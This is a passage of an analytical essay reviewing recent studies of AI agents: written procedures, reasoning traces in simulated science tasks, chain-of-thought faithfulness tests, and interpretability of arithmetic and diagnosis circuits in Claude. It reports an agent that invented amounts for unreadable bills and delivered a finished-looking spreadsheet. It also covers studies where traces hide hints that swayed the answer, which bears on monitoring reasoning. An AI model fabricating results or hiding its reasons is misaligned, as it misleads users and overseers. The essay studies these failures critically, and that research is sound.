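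Recording the expert instead also leaves gaps. *LegacyWorld* (2026) compares instructions written with experts' help to those Gemini 3.1 Pro reconstructs from a screen recording of the same work. A recording may not show keyboard shortcuts, and it cannot show an assumption the expert never visibly acts on. A video of a physician prescribing a different antibiotic for a six-year-old would not show that she was thinking about the child's teeth.

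### Procedures from people and procedures from agents

Incomplete instructions may still be useful. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 87 professional tasks with 18 combinations of base model and scaffold. Each agent attempted every task with and without a folder of written procedures, which the industry calls skills. Some folders also included scripts or reference notes. People wrote the folders from existing expertise in the field, and the researchers rejected any that gave away the solution to a particular task.

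The procedures raised the average pass rate from 33.9 to 50.5 per cent. In one task, agents had to find which river stations were at risk of flooding. Without the procedure, they used simple thresholds or the wrong statistical distribution, and passed 1.9 per cent of the time. With a procedure that named the distribution the US Geological Survey uses and explained how to apply it, they passed 68.5 per cent of the time. This method is standard in hydrology, so it was probably in the models' training data. If so, the models lacked the physicist's ability to see from the problem which principle applies.

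The average gain overstates what a typical office could expect. Li and colleagues accepted only tasks that written procedures made significantly easier, and chose procedures of well above average quality. Some of the gain also came from ready-made scripts, which an agent can run without understanding them. A NASA team found smaller gains when it turned experts' practice into written specifications for an agent that searches for Earth science data. *Collaborative Agent Reasoning Engineering (CARE)* (Ramachandran, Jha and Ramasubramanian, 2026) compared this agent with another that had the same model and tools. The agent with the specifications scored 71.7 per cent against 69.1 per cent on 621 synthetic queries, and 27.2 per cent against 20.2 per cent on 43 queries written by experts.

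Agents also have to know which procedure to use. *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild* (2026) found that performance on 84 of the SkillsBench tasks dropped substantially when agents had to decide for themselves which procedures to open and pick the useful ones from among others.

Li and colleagues then had three agents write their own procedures.

| Agent | No procedure | Its own procedure | People's procedure |
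|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | 43.0% | 34.9% | 61.2% |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | 46.8% | 35.5% | 66.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | 36.0% | 24.5% | 60.8% |

It is tempting to conclude that agents cannot put expertise into words. *SoK* (2026), a survey, drew much that conclusion from an earlier version of the benchmark, in which agents' own procedures lowered the pass rate by 1.3 points. (The tasks have changed between versions, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, so the two results are not directly comparable.)

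The study's design makes this conclusion doubtful. One session of the agent was told to write the procedure without solving the task, and a fresh session was then supposed to use it. A surgeon would also do badly at writing a manual for an operation she had never performed. Li and colleagues examined 12 runs from Codex and Gemini CLI, and in 10 of them the second session never opened the procedure. In Claude Code, writing the procedure sometimes used up effort that the task needed.

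Some of the procedures that agents wrote were wrong, though. In a task about a scanned object, an agent told its successor that the measurements were in millimetres. The successor accepted this and got a mass wrong by a factor of about a thousand. People had warned against this assumption in their own procedure for the task. The assumption was somewhat defensible, however, because the benchmark's maintainers later changed the scoring to accept millimetres as well.

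Whether a procedure helps also depends on why the agent was failing. When Wang and colleagues gave an agent the human workflow for the scanned bills, it went through them one by one and produced a correct spreadsheet. On a data analysis job that a program could easily do, the human workflow made no difference. The agent apparently already knew the steps but could not navigate the file storage. Once a person fetched the files, it finished the analysis correctly. These are single cases, but they suggest that a written workflow helps an agent that has chosen a poor method and does little for one that can't carry out a good method. The same limit presumably applies to placing the reasoning from a successful run in an agent's history.

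### When a different route is better

One objection to all these comparisons is that an agent need not work as people do. Block made this point about Martians, and it applies to office work too. A program can clean a table of 10,000 rows faster than a person with a mouse, and with fewer mistakes. Making an agent click through the rows, as most of the freelancers in Wang's study would have done, would only make it worse at the job. On jobs that both the agents and the freelancers completed, the agents took 88.3 per cent less time.

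The law students also differed from one another. They took different paths through scenarios of similar complexity, and Das and colleagues regard all of these paths as valid. A law professor compared students' agreements with models' drafts for two businesses. In one case, the model had worked straight through the task, yet he preferred its draft because it was clearer and provided for the owners' children, whom the student had overlooked.

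Human procedures can even make agents perform worse. On 13 of the 87 SkillsBench tasks, agents did slightly worse with people's instructions than without them. The largest drop was 7.4 points, or four runs out of 54, so chance could explain any one of these cases. But when Li and colleagues read the runs, they found agents abandoning a simple approach that worked and using a more complicated one that the instructions recommended. Like MYCIN's tetracycline rule, the instructions described one correct method without its limits, and an expert would have known when to ignore either of them.

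The objection therefore holds against any test that rewards an agent just for working like a professional. It does not excuse an agent that invents its data, because the amounts then no longer depend on the bills. A difference in method counts against an agent when it means the agent loses access to a relevant fact or skips a check that would have caught a mistake.

Workers who choose the same tool can respond differently when it fails. Like the agent, one of the freelancers tried to process the bills with a program. Both failed, but the freelancer saw that the software was reading the bills badly and abandoned the job, while the agent delivered a spreadsheet that looked finished. Researchers could test for this difference by giving each worker a folder that includes an unreadable bill, or one whose items don't add up to its total, and recording only how the worker handles that bill.

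## Reading an agent's written reasoning

The agent that invented amounts for bills it could not read gave no sign of this in its reasoning trace. But when an agent writes down what it suspects, finds and concludes, a reader can check whether the findings changed the conclusions. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) checked this for agents working in eight areas of science. The study covered more than 25,000 trials with GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, and concluded that such agents can carry out scientific procedures but do not reason scientifically.

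Some of the tasks, such as running a molecular simulation or operating an atomic force microscope, have a known procedure. In others, the agent has to work out something hidden, such as a molecule's structure from its spectra, the layout of a resistor network, or the metals dissolved in a solution.

### Identifying metals in a solution

The task of identifying dissolved metals comes from introductory chemistry courses. The agent can add reagents to a sample, filter off solids, measure acidity and do flame tests. A program uses thermodynamic data to calculate the results, so the agent can try experiments that nobody scripted. The sample is limited, and each flame test uses up a millilitre of it. The easiest version has three to five candidate metals with distinct chemistry, and the hardest has 15 or more, some of which react alike. With its better scaffold, Claude Sonnet 4.5 identified the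 metals correctly in 60 per cent of runs on the easiest version, 46 per cent on the middle one and 28 per cent on the hardest. Neither of the other models got above 16 per cent on any version.

Suppose that adding chloride produces a white solid. Silver and lead both do this, but ammonia dissolves silver chloride and leaves lead chloride alone. In a good run, the trace might contain these steps:

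| Step | Label |
|---|---|
| "The solid could be silver chloride" | Hypothesis |
| Adds ammonia | Test |
| The solid does not dissolve | Evidence |
| "Silver chloride would have dissolved" | Judgement |
| "Lead is more likely" | Update |
| Settles on lead | Commitment |

Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the models being evaluated, labelled the steps in this way and drew links between them, for example from a test to its result. Software then searched the links for patterns, classifying a hypothesis with no link to a test as an untested claim and a result with no link to any later step as ignored evidence.

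By this count, agents ignored evidence in 68 per cent of traces and never updated a belief in 71 per cent. They revised a hypothesis because of contrary evidence in 26 per cent, and ran several independent tests of one hypothesis in 7 per cent.

Some failures are obvious. In one run, Claude proposed that a molecule was an isopropyl ester, but the simulated spectrum showed six hydrogen atoms at a position where the real one showed three. Claude wrote "So this isn't isopropyl ester", then blamed the mismatch on errors in the simulation and submitted the isopropyl ester as its answer.

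### What counts as ignoring evidence

The 68 per cent is the share of traces in which the agent left at least one result unused, not the share of results that it ignored. An agent that got 15 results per run and had a 93 per cent chance of using each would still leave at least one unused in about two thirds of its runs (1 − 0.93¹⁵ = 0.66). Under the labelling rules, everything a tool returned also counted as evidence, which would include a notice that a file had been saved. This may be why agents "ignored" evidence most often in the routine procedures (82 per cent of traces) and least often in the tasks that required hypotheses (60 per cent).

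The results for each model give another reason for caution.

| Pattern | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-4o | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left a result unused | 81% | 77% | 35% |
| Left a hypothesis untested | 48% | 44% | 72% |
| Left a contradiction unresolved | 23% | 24% | 8% |
| Never revised a hypothesis | 57% | 78% | 82% |
| Revised a hypothesis on contrary evidence | 41% | 21% | 13% |
| Ran several tests of one hypothesis | 13% | 2% | 6% |

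Claude was the most successful of the three models and left results unused most often. It also tended to make more tool calls, so it had more results to leave unused. On belief revision, it did better than the others, which suggests that this behaviour can improve as models do. (The appendix contradicts itself here. Its text puts contrary-evidence revision at 4 per cent for Claude and 1 per cent for GPT-4o, but only the table's figures fit the averages in the main text.)

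An agent has no need to revise its hypothesis if the first one was right, or if the task didn't require one. The row on unresolved contradictions comes closer to the criterion of belief revision because it covers only cases where there was evidence against the hypothesis. Those rates, between 8 and 24 per cent, are much lower than the headline figures.

The labels are also open to doubt. The percentages come from 626 labelled traces, not all 25,000 runs. Three experts checked the labels on 25 of these traces and agreed with the model 95.7 per cent of the time, slightly more often than they agreed with each other. But they apparently marked only the labels and links the model had made, so they probably would not have caught links it missed. Evidence counts as ignored, and a claim as untested, when such a link is missing. The model was told to leave out any link it was unsure of. It also read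 each trace in windows of 20 messages, so it could easily miss the link between a result and the agent's use of it much later.

In one of the paper's own examples, GPT-4o mistook a folder for the file that its simulation needed. By a later run in the same excerpt, the agent's script pointed to a file inside the folder. The agent had corrected the mistake without saying so, so the labels recorded no update, and the paper presents the mistake as a belief that the agent never revised.

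Ríos-García and colleagues write that a human practitioner would adapt to the task where the agents do not, but their paper and its appendices include no traces from people. A chemist's notes might well contain unused results and untested hunches too. All three models are also old. The newest is from September 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several stronger generations. The study is good evidence that agents of that period sometimes noticed a contradiction and then dismissed it, but we don't know how much more often they did so than chemists.

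### Continuing someone else's run

The researchers also tested whether a good start would help. They chose tasks that an agent solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time and copied steps from an earlier run into the agent's history. The software repeated every copied tool call to put the simulated laboratory in the matching state, and the agent then continued as if it had taken those steps itself. Some runs began with the first one or two steps of a successful attempt, and others with all but the last one or two. A parallel set of runs used steps from failed attempts.

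On a task that involved building a machine-learning model, giving the agent one or two good steps was enough to raise its success rate. On the chemical analysis and spectroscopy tasks, one or two good steps did not help, and success rose sharply only when the agent received nearly all of a successful run. When the agent received nearly all of a failed run, its success rate fell to 12 per cent or less on those tasks but stayed at 40 per cent or more on the machine-learning task.

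The abstract's claim that poor reasoning persists even with a nearly complete successful run as context goes beyond this evidence. The experiment measured whether agents succeeded, not how they reasoned, and they succeeded more often with that much help. It is also unsurprising that early steps added little, because most runs on the metals probably begin similarly, by looking up the available reagents and the possible metals. A run that lacks only its last step nearly reveals the answer.

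In the failed runs of the chemical analysis, the copied steps had used up some of the sample, so the agent may have been unable to repeat a bad experiment. The spectroscopy task has no sample to use up, so an agent that doubted its history could have looked at the spectra again. But the agent usually didn't recover, which suggests that it adopted the wrong conclusion along with the steps. A chemist who inherited a colleague's nearly finished analysis might also be misled, which would be easy to test by giving a chemist the same history.

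### Four successes in a row

An agent that solves a task half the time can look excellent or hopeless, depending on how one counts. If each run succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, then over k runs

chance that all succeed = pᵏ

chance that at least one succeeds = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each run independently has a 0.5 chance of being right, the chance that all four runs are right is 0.06, and the chance that at least one is right is 0.94. The second figure matters to someone who can recognise a correct answer, such as a mathematician with a proof checker, who can run the agent four times and keep whichever proof passes. A chemist with an unknown sample usually can't tell which of four different lists of metals is right, and so has to care about the chance that all four runs are right.

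The two figures together can also distinguish between agents with the same average success rate. Suppose that two agents each succeed in half of their runs on a set of ten tasks. Agent A has an even chance on every task, while Agent B always solves five of them and never solves the other five.

| | Average success | All four runs succeed | At least one run succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 50% | 6% | 94% |
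| Agent B | 50% | 50% | 50% |

Agent B, like a routine expert, has a limited but dependable skill, so a user can learn which tasks to give it. Agent A can do every task, but not reliably enough for a user to depend on it for any of them.

In the chemical analysis and the spectroscopy, the chance that all runs succeeded fell below 5 per cent within four to six runs. The researchers used only tasks that the agent solved between 20 and 80 per cent of the time, which excluded any it solved every time, so a steep fall like Agent A's was almost inevitable. The fall is a real problem for users who face such tasks, but it is not evidence that the agents reason badly, because a careful chemist with an even chance of success on each sample would show the same decline.

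### How much the scaffold matters

Ríos-García and colleagues argue that better scaffolds cannot repair these faults. They fitted a statistical model to the differences in success between runs. According to the abstract, the base model accounts for 41.4 per cent of the explained variation and the scaffold for 1.5 per cent. But the 41.4 per cent covers only the base model's measured reasoning ability. Including its knowledge raises its share to 45.2 per cent.

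The study measured reasoning ability with 20 to 29 multiple-choice questions in each area. One question describes an agent whose document search has returned nothing and asks what it should do next. The correct answer is to try a different query. Models that answer such questions well also tend to do well on the tasks. But the study included only three models, and anything else that made Claude better than GPT-4o would also correlate with its score on the questions, so the analysis cannot show that reasoning caused the better task performance.

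The figure for scaffolds comes from comparing two simple ones. In ReAct, the base model writes its reasoning and tool requests as one stream of text. The other scaffold uses the model developer's format for tool requests. Unlike MAI-DxO, neither tells the model to look for evidence against its leading hypothesis, and the paper acknowledges that more elaborate designs were not tested.

Even these two scaffolds produced very different results for one model. On a task of placing a molecule on a catalyst's surface, GPT-OSS-120B failed every time with ReAct and succeeded every time with the other scaffold. On the easiest version of planning a chemical synthesis, its success rate rose from 5 to 78 per cent. It gave replies that broke the required format in 41 per cent of its traces. Claude's results differed less between scaffolds, and not always in the same direction. The statistical model estimated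 a single effect of the scaffold for all three base models, so a scaffold that severely hurt one model's results and barely affected the others' would look unimportant.

### People thinking aloud

Kargupta and colleagues provide part of the missing human comparison, though with easier problems and no specialists. They collected 54 records of 18 educated adults thinking aloud as they solved problems, and about 192,000 traces of 18 models dating from 2025 or earlier. They then looked for their 28 elements of reasoning in both. In a hand-labelled sample of 30 traces, people showed clear self-awareness, such as assessing what they knew, in 49 per cent of their traces, and models did so in 19 per cent of theirs. For abstraction, the figures were 54 and 36 per cent.

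One problem asks whether dominoes can cover a chessboard that has lost two opposite corners. A participant explained in 166 tokens that the missing corners have the same colour, while each domino covers one square of each colour. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 7,632 tokens, listed squares one by one, and at one point wrongly stated that there were equal numbers of black and white squares. But the puzzle is famous, so the participant's short, abstract answer may have come from remembering the trick.

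Another participant had to design a reform of American healthcare payments. They found a web page listing four kinds of system, ranked them on three criteria and were surprised when paying doctors directly ranked first. The annotators found many elements in this record, including choosing a strategy, evaluating a source and self-awareness, but a health economist would hardly call it expert reasoning. The elements show which kinds of thinking someone did but don't measure how well they did it.

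Kargupta and colleagues also compared how common each element was in the models' traces with how strongly it was associated with correct answers. Logical coherence appeared in 91 per cent of traces but was only weakly associated with success. Fitting the problem to specialist knowledge, roughly what the physicists did when they recognised a conservation-of-energy problem, appeared in 20 per cent and was more strongly associated with success. They conclude that models underuse the elements that matter most.

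This pattern is partly a result of how the measure works. It compares the success rate of traces containing an element with the success rate of all traces. If 91 per cent of traces contain the element, their success rate can be at most 1.1 times the overall rate (1 / 0.91), because the two groups are nearly the same. If only 20 per cent contain it, their success rate could be up to five times the overall rate. A common element will therefore tend to look useless by this measure, even if no trace could succeed without it.

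### Prompting for better reasoning

Kargupta and colleagues extracted a typical order of elements for each type of problem from the successful traces and turned it into instructions. For a diagnosis, the instructions might tell a model to choose a strategy first, then consider which kinds of cause are possible. According to the paper's abstract, these instructions improved performance by up to 66.7 per cent.

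That figure is the relative gain of one small model on one type of problem. A rise from 30 to 50 per cent correct would be a gain of that size. The average gain across models and problem types was 2.0 per cent. Qwen3-14B gained 22.5 per cent on average and DeepScaleR-1.5B lost 52.6 per cent. These averages exclude design problems, on which every model's accuracy fell to zero with the instructions.

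Part of the gains may also come from how the problems were selected. For each model, the researchers picked equal numbers of problems that it had previously got right and wrong, and they seem to have compared its new answers with the old ones rather than with a fresh attempt without instructions. Models' answers vary from run to run, so a score can rise on a second try even without instructions. For example, a model that repeated 90 per cent of its earlier successes and solved 40 per cent of its earlier failures would go from 25 correct answers out of 50 to about 32 or 33, a gain of about 30 per cent.

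These results fit better with those of Ríos-García and colleagues than they first appear to. An instruction about how to reason is part of a scaffold, and in both studies the scaffold had a small effect on average but large effects on particular models. Neither study measured whether such instructions make an agent revise its hypothesis when a result contradicts it.

The largest average gains came on case analyses, diagnoses and dilemmas, some of which have no checkable answer. On these tasks, GPT-4o judged each response against one written by Claude Sonnet 4.5. Language models may be poor judges of such work, because they seem to give higher scores to reasoning that displays its structure. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?* compares two ways of prompting a model to analyse a collection of documents on machine learning, hand surgery or defence policy. One used a single prompt, and the other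 led the model through separate steps, such as uncovering hidden assumptions, looking for what was absent and arguing the opposite case. Judges based on Claude Opus 4.6 scored the second method between 15.6 and 32.0 per cent higher, and judges based on two other models also scored it higher.

Four experts compared the analyses without knowing which method had produced each one. Two preferred the single prompt because its output was more concrete and stayed closer to the facts, one preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no real difference. The two who preferred the single prompt considered the hidden assumptions that the AI judges had rated highly to be common knowledge in the field. When AI judges chose between the versions without any scoring criteria, they picked the structured one 96.2 per cent of the time. The experts showed no such consensus, though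 four people are too few to establish what experts prefer.

### When the trace leaves out the reason

All these studies treat the trace as a record of how the agent reached its answer. But an agent might use a result without mentioning it, as GPT-4o did with the folder, or write a sound argument for an answer it reached another way. Faithfulness is the degree to which a trace matches the process that produced the answer.

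Researchers usually test it by planting a hint. They ask a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with an addition such as a remark that an expert favours option C. If the model switches to C, the hint evidently influenced it, and a faithful trace should say so. The faithfulness rate is

traces that acknowledge the hint / traces in which the hint changed the answer

Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that in 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic found rates of 25 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. He ran the same kind of test on 12 open models and got rates from 39.7 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than size did.

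How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the type of hint. They acknowledged a user's or expert's opinion 54 per cent of the time, and a hint that worked through consistency 36 per cent of the time. Young also describes a study of logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 mentioned 94.6 per cent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 per cent of helpful ones. The measured rate also depends on how "acknowledge" is defined. Three methods of classifying the same 10,276 traces gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

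A keyword search found an acknowledgement in about 87.5 per cent of the traces but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. This is similar to the behaviour of the models that spotted a faulty premise in a request but did not tell the user. A physician who sees only an agent's conclusion and a tidy justification therefore has less information than one who can read the whole trace.

Medical notes often contain the equivalent of a planted hint. In the emergency study, o1 might have taken a diagnosis from a remark in the treating physician's notes and then used the patient's symptoms to support it. Its written reasoning would still have looked like a diagnosis from symptoms. Tests with planted hints may nevertheless exaggerate the problem, because few questions include the answer. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for unfaithfulness without planted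 hints, for example by asking contradictory questions and checking whether a model justifies the same answer to both. Reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

### Using a trace to predict the next answer

A newer test measures whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next, much like the criterion that a stated rule should predict the answers to new cases. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) introduces a version that uses pairs of similar real cases, and finds that models' explanations do help. *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) gives an example with two patients who are identical except that the second has a higher genetic risk of diabetes. The model predicts whether the first patient has diabetes and explains why. Other language models then guess what it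 will predict for the second patient, with and without having read the explanation. Faithfulness is measured by how much the explanation improves their guesses.

This test is more useful to a physician than the planted hint, because she also needs to know what the agent would say about a slightly different patient. But it is a less direct test of what produced the answer, because an agent that always followed its first impression and then described that impression accurately in medical terms would also be easy to predict.

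Researchers have begun to train models on tests of this kind. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), the trained model gives its reasons for answering "yes", writes that it is deferring to the user's opinion, and answers "no". The trace has become more faithful, but the answer still depends on the user's opinion instead of the evidence. A faithful trace can therefore contain bad reasoning, and it is valuable partly because it lets readers see that reasoning.

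There is little public evidence about how faithfully the strongest current models report their reasoning. According to *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (November 2026), no leading developer reports a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI each report some tests, but they measure and report faithfulness differently. Google DeepMind does not cover it systematically in its safety reports. The low faithfulness rates from 2025 may be out of date, and outsiders cannot easily tell by how much.

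People's explanations of their reasoning can be incomplete too. Physicians often could not justify the rules they followed, surgeons left out steps when they taught an operation, and a judge swayed by sympathy for a defendant would be unlikely to say so in a written opinion. To find out whether models are worse, researchers could plant a colleague's diagnosis in a patient's file, give the file to physicians, and count how many of the physicians swayed by the diagnosis mention it.

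Unlike the surgeon, who explains the operation afterwards, a model writes its trace before the answer and reads it back as it continues, so the trace can help produce the answer. Researchers can test this by cutting a trace short or inserting a mistake and seeing whether the answer changes. Young notes that Lanham and colleagues did this with earlier Claude models and found that the trace's influence varied a great deal from task to task. Ríos-García and colleagues copied failed runs into their agents' histories and found a strong influence, although those runs included tool results as well as written reasoning. On tasks where the answer stays the same however the trace is changed, the network's internal computations must determine it.

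## Looking inside the model

A model's written explanation can differ from the computation that produced its answer, but researchers can examine the computation directly. A language model is a long series of arithmetic operations, so anyone with a copy can save every intermediate number, change some of them and rerun the rest. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability use this access, which nobody has to a physician's brain, to find out how a model reached an answer, including whether it worked the answer out or recalled it.

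### Features, circuits and interventions

The raw numbers are hard to read, partly because a single artificial neuron often responds to several unrelated things. So researchers look for features, patterns of activity that correspond to something recognisable, such as Texas or a number ending in 6. A circuit is a group of features or other components that together carry out a task.

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) mapped circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. They trained a more readable network, with 30 million features, to imitate parts of the model, and used it to trace which features activated which others on a given prompt. Such a map is only a hypothesis about the original model, so they tested it by suppressing or adding features in the original and checking whether the answer changed as the map predicted.

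One prompt was an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas. The map showed two routes to Claude's answer, "Austin". One went from Dallas to Texas and then from Texas to Austin, while the other was a shortcut from "Dallas" and "capital" straight to "Austin", as if Claude had memorised the association. When the researchers replaced the Texas features with California ones, Claude answered "Sacramento", so its answer depended on the step through the state. The original answer alone could not have shown this, because both routes lead to Austin.

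### Information a model encodes and information it uses

Researchers often examine a network with a probe, a simple program trained to predict some fact from the network's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the network encodes the fact, but the network may not use it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) caution against concluding too much from the mere presence of information in their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*.

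Othello-GPT is a network trained on lists of moves from the board game Othello, in which one move can flip many of the opponent's discs. Its developers never showed it the board or the rules. Beckmann and Queloz describe how probes could read the state of all 64 squares from its activity almost perfectly. Two research teams then edited that activity, for example to change the colour of a disc, and the network switched to moves that were legal only on the edited board.

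| Level of evidence | What researchers examine | Finding in Othello-GPT |
|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | The answers | It names legal moves |
| Representational | What the internal activity encodes | A probe can read the board |
| Mechanistic | What happens when they change the activity | Editing the internal board changes the moves |

Mechanistic evidence is the strongest of the three, but it covers only the task the researchers tested, because a network may use a representation for one task and not for another.

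Interventions can also mislead. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) recalls a 2009 study in which a standard analysis of brain scans found signs of social emotion in a dead salmon. The paper warns that probes, and even causal analyses, can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing. An explanation of a trained network is more convincing if the same method finds no such explanation in a random one.

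### How Claude adds 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 along several paths at once. One path estimated the size of the answer, with features that represented adding a number near 36 to a number near 60 and led to a sum of about 92. Another worked out the last digit exactly, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together the paths gave 95. The schoolbook method instead adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes down the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9.

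A simplified version shows why no step has to carry the 1. If the estimate is 92 and the last digit is 5, the answer is 95, the closest number to 92 that ends in 5. Numbers with the same last digit are ten apart, so this works for any estimate less than five away from the true sum.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it described carrying the 1. They suggest that Claude learned to explain addition from people's explanations and learned to add separately. They had first asked for a one-word answer, so Claude had no written working to consult. Still, the example shows that a system can give a correct answer and describe a correct method that it did not use.

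The path for the last digit works like a small lookup table, but the pattern it matches is abstract. The feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was also active in astronomical tables and academic references. In one reference, Claude had to predict the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the first volume was 1959, so the answer is 1959 + 36 = 1995, although the sum isn't written in the text. When the researchers swapped in the feature for adding two numbers that end in 9, Claude predicted 1998. Claude reuses a few stored digit sums wherever addition is needed, unlike Block's imaginary machine, which needed a stored reply for every conversation.

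### A bag of heuristics

An earlier study of open models, *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), also found many small rules in place of the schoolbook method. The team examined four models, including Llama 3 8B. To find which components mattered for a problem such as 226 − 68, they swapped in activity from unrelated problems, much as Studdiford and Lupyan did with stories. In the later layers, about 200 neurons per layer (1.5 per cent) were enough to produce correct answers.

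Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One responded when the result of a subtraction lay between 150 and 180, and made all the numbers in that range more likely. Others responded to the range of one of the two numbers, to a pattern of digits or to a remainder. Each rule makes many possible answers slightly more likely, and the combined effect is largest for the correct one, 158. Nikankin and colleagues concluded that the models use a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorised answers.

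*Addition in Four Movements* (2025) divides earlier research on addition into an algorithmic camp and a heuristic one. The distinction depends partly on how a method is described, since "estimate the sum, then correct the last digit" sounds like an algorithm when written down. How widely a method applies matters more in practice. Carrying works for numbers of any length, while a neuron tuned to results between 150 and 180 helps only within that range. Models seem to represent carries in some form. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that a model's activity while adding several numbers is organised by digit and, within each digit, by whether there is a carry. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) finds largely separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds, and suggests that other mechanisms handle the carry.

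In *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026) tested whether these neurons depend on the form of the problem. In three Llama 3 models, they found a compact set of neurons that contributed to the answer whether the sum appeared in symbols, Python code or a word problem. So a model that fails a reworded problem doesn't necessarily have a separate mechanism for each wording.

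They also looked at arithmetic problems that a model solved in one format but failed in another. Copying the shared neurons' activity from the successful run into the failed one corrected more than 97 per cent of the failures in addition and subtraction. They infer that the failures come from the state of the shared circuit. This is weaker evidence than the overlap, because the copied neurons are in layers where the answer has already formed. Copying their activity from a run with the same numbers may just supply the right answer without showing what went wrong.

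### From memorised sums to a rule

Training can replace memorised answers with a rule while the network's answers to familiar problems stay the same, a change researchers call grokking. Beckmann and Queloz describe the best-understood case, in which Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small network to add numbers modulo 113. The numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, like hours on a clock, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. The network soon got every sum in its training data right but did badly on all others, as one would expect if it had memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the data, its accuracy on new sums rose to nearly 100 per cent.

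The network had learned to treat numbers as angles. A number a becomes a turn through a/113 of a circle, and adding b means turning further. It scores each possible answer c by

cos(2πk(a + b − c) / 113)

where k is how many times faster than the basic rate the angle turns. The score reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. One value of k is not precise enough, so the network adds up the scores for five. The table shows the principle for 55 + 71 with two values chosen for illustration.

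| Possible answer | k = 1 | k = 40 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 12 | 1.00 | −0.61 | 0.39 |
| 30 | 0.59 | 0.99 | 1.58 |

Only 13 scores well at both k = 1 and k = 40. The wrong answer 12 scores almost as well as 13 at k = 1, and 30 scores almost as well at k = 40.

Nanda and colleagues switched off different parts of the network at various points in training and found that the rule had formed before accuracy on new sums jumped. The jump came as a penalty on large weights gradually removed the memorised answers. So for a while the network contained the rule, although its test scores still suggested memorisation. *Assign and Add* (2026) found the same wave-like features in another small model that learned modular addition.

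### Three tiers of understanding

Beckmann and Queloz use findings like these to distinguish three tiers of understanding. In conceptual understanding, a model connects different appearances of the same thing. Claude 3 Sonnet had a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge that responded to pictures of the bridge and to descriptions in several languages. When researchers amplified the feature and asked Claude about its physical form, Claude answered that it was the bridge. In state-of-the-world understanding, a model connects such features into facts. These facts may be fixed, such as Marie Curie having been a physicist, or may change, as the board does with each move in Othello. In principled understanding, a compact circuit replaces separate cases, as it did in modular addition.

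A network can reach the top tier without understanding why its method works. The small network can add any two numbers on its 113-hour clock, but it cannot recognise a problem that calls for ordinary addition. MYCIN's tetracycline rule was compact too, but an expert also has to know when a rule fails. Beckmann and Queloz accept part of this. They call the network's understanding "crystallized" because the circuit is fixed once training ends. They treat discovering a new principle during a task as a separate ability, which resembles adaptive expertise.

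They also hold that the higher tiers coexist with memorised text and shallow heuristics in a "motley mix" of mechanisms that run in parallel with little central control. Other researchers have separated some of these mechanisms. Removing the weights that a model needs only in special cases suppressed its word-for-word recitation and recall of facts, but largely spared its logical reasoning. In other experiments, mechanisms that responded to an argument's content outweighed a circuit that processed its logical form, so the model tended to reject valid arguments with absurd premises. The attention heads that made a Gemma model's answers about soup and stoves more human-like also responded to content.

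Beckmann and Queloz conclude that even broad success does not justify giving a model the trust that people give to someone who relies on a few unifying principles, because shallow heuristics might have produced that success. This is too strong if it means that a mixture of rules is unreliable in itself. Estimating a sum and correcting its last digit works, even though children learn a different method. The turning circles are even stranger, and they work for nearly every pair of numbers.

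Knowing the mechanism is useful whether or not it resembles a person's, because it suggests where the system will fail. If Claude's estimate is off by between five and fifteen but its last digit is right, then under the simplified account the answer should be wrong by exactly ten. A tester could look for such errors in sums that are hard to estimate, and an agent could avoid them by using a calculator.

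### A diagnosis inside Claude

Lindsey and colleagues also traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku handled a simple medical case. A 32-year-old woman who is 30 weeks pregnant has severe pain in the upper right of her abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, high blood pressure and mildly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. This is a good choice because visual disturbances are a warning sign of preeclampsia, a dangerous pregnancy condition.

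The prompt did not mention preeclampsia, but Claude's features for it were active. The features for pregnancy contributed most to activating them, followed by those for blood pressure. Features for gallbladder and bile duct diseases, the main alternative diagnosis, were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, Claude instead suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits gallbladder and bile duct diseases. Claude had therefore formed a hypothesis and used it to choose its question.

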